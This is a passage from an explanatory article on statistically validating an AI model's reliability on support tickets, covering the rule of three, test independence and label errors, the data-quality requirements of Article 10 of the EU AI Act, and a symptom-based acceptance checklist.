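The company should choose the number of tests and the permitted number of failures in advance. If it adds tests after every failure until the result looks acceptable, the 95% no longer holds.

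Software that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1%, has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. Software with a failure rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance.

The tests must also use the kind of case the claim is about. Three thousand tests on ordinary tickets without a failure support a claim of 99.9% reliability for tickets in general. Only about 27 of those tickets report stolen accounts, so for stolen accounts alone the tests support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 11%. At 2,000 tickets a day, of which 0.9% report stolen accounts, the company would need 167 days to collect 3,000 such reports. For stolen accounts with a disputed charge, which arrive at two a day, it would need about four years. In practice, it will have to make a weaker claim about these tickets or keep sending them to a person.

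Ten versions of each of 300 tickets don't count as 3,000 independent tests, because a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. After correcting a failure, the company needs to test the model on new tickets, because the old ones no longer provide a clean test.

The calculation also assumes that the test labels are right. If 1% of them contain random errors, even a perfect model will appear to fail about 30 times in 3,000 tests, so someone has to check each apparent failure. If the labels share the model's systematic errors, the test may show no failures, and the rule of three will give a low estimate of the failure rate even though the model is repeating those errors.

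### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include some used in education and employment. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", given the system's intended purpose. The Commission's summary, which isn't legally binding, leaves out that qualification and describes the data as free of errors.

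The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, changed other paragraphs of Article 10 but not this wording, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. It also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Another law firm, Garrigues, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products.

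| Condition | What Article 10 asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Representative and complete data that suit the place, people and setting of use, and a search for gaps | How many rare cases are enough |
| Correctness | As few errors as possible for the intended purpose, and stated assumptions about what the data measure | Who decides the desired output, and what error rate is acceptable |
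| Consistency | Suitable practices for labelling and cleaning | Whether like inputs must have like outputs, and whether anyone must measure agreement |

Representative data can still contain too few edge cases to learn from. For example, a corpus may have the true share of stolen-account reports but very few of them. The article's requirement for correctness is close to the condition set by Reiter and colleagues, since whether an error matters depends on the system's purpose. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes clear that the requirement also covers labels. The requirement to state assumptions could have exposed the problem in the hospital software, whose developers used medical costs as a measure of medical need.

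Article 10 does not mention consistency between labels. Suppose two recruiters assess past job applications for a training corpus. One insists on a degree and the other accepts equivalent experience. The employer might defend either standard, so neither recruiter is obviously wrong, but similar applicants get different labels. A regulator could argue that these inconsistencies are errors if the purpose is to treat applicants alike. The article's rules on bias could also apply if the difference harmed a protected group. But the article does not require the employer to have both recruiters label the same applications, measure their agreement or record who supplied each label.

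The article also sets the same quality criteria for training and testing data without requiring them to come from different sources. A builder could therefore follow its list of practices, hold out part of a faulty corpus for testing, and still miss the corpus's systematic errors.

### Acceptance checklist

Before accepting a system, the company can use this table to trace test results back to the data. The middle column gives the most likely fault. The check in the last column should come before collecting more examples or retraining.

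| Symptom | Probable violation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The score is high on held-out examples and much lower on fresh ones | Coverage, or near-copies in the held-out test | Compare the kinds of case in the corpus with those in real use, and search for near-copies |
| The overall score is good but one kind of case does badly | Coverage, or a systematic error in that kind | Count the examples of that kind, then read their labels against the criteria |
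| New kinds of case keep appearing after release | Coverage | Estimate the unseen share with the Good-Turing method, and look for a channel that the corpus left out |
| The model gives confident answers to inputs that it should decline | Coverage | Test it on inputs that belong to no category, and pass uncertain ones to a person |
| Experts reject outputs that match the corpus | Correctness | Find out who produced the examples, and under what constraints |
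| The model agrees with the old labels but not with independent ones | Correctness | Sort the disagreements by kind and direction, and relabel the kinds where they cluster |
| Accuracy falls when someone removes an irrelevant mark or phrase | Correctness, or a clue that exists only in the corpus | Read the labels of the examples whose answers changed, and retrain without the clue |
| Answers to unrelated questions get worse after fine-tuning | Correctness | Compare with a model fine-tuned on good answers to the same requests |
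| Rewording an input changes the answer | Consistency, or too few examples of that kind | Have two people label the same sample, and look for near-identical inputs with different labels |
| The output mixes styles that no single person mixes | Consistency | Break the examples down by author |
| Careful people disagree about the test labels | Consistency | Ask for their reasons, then clarify the criteria or add the missing input |
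| One person corrects far more outputs than the others | Consistency | Give several people the same outputs to correct |
| There are no failures, but also few tests | None shown yet | Divide 3 by the number of independent tests of that kind, and compare the result with the target |
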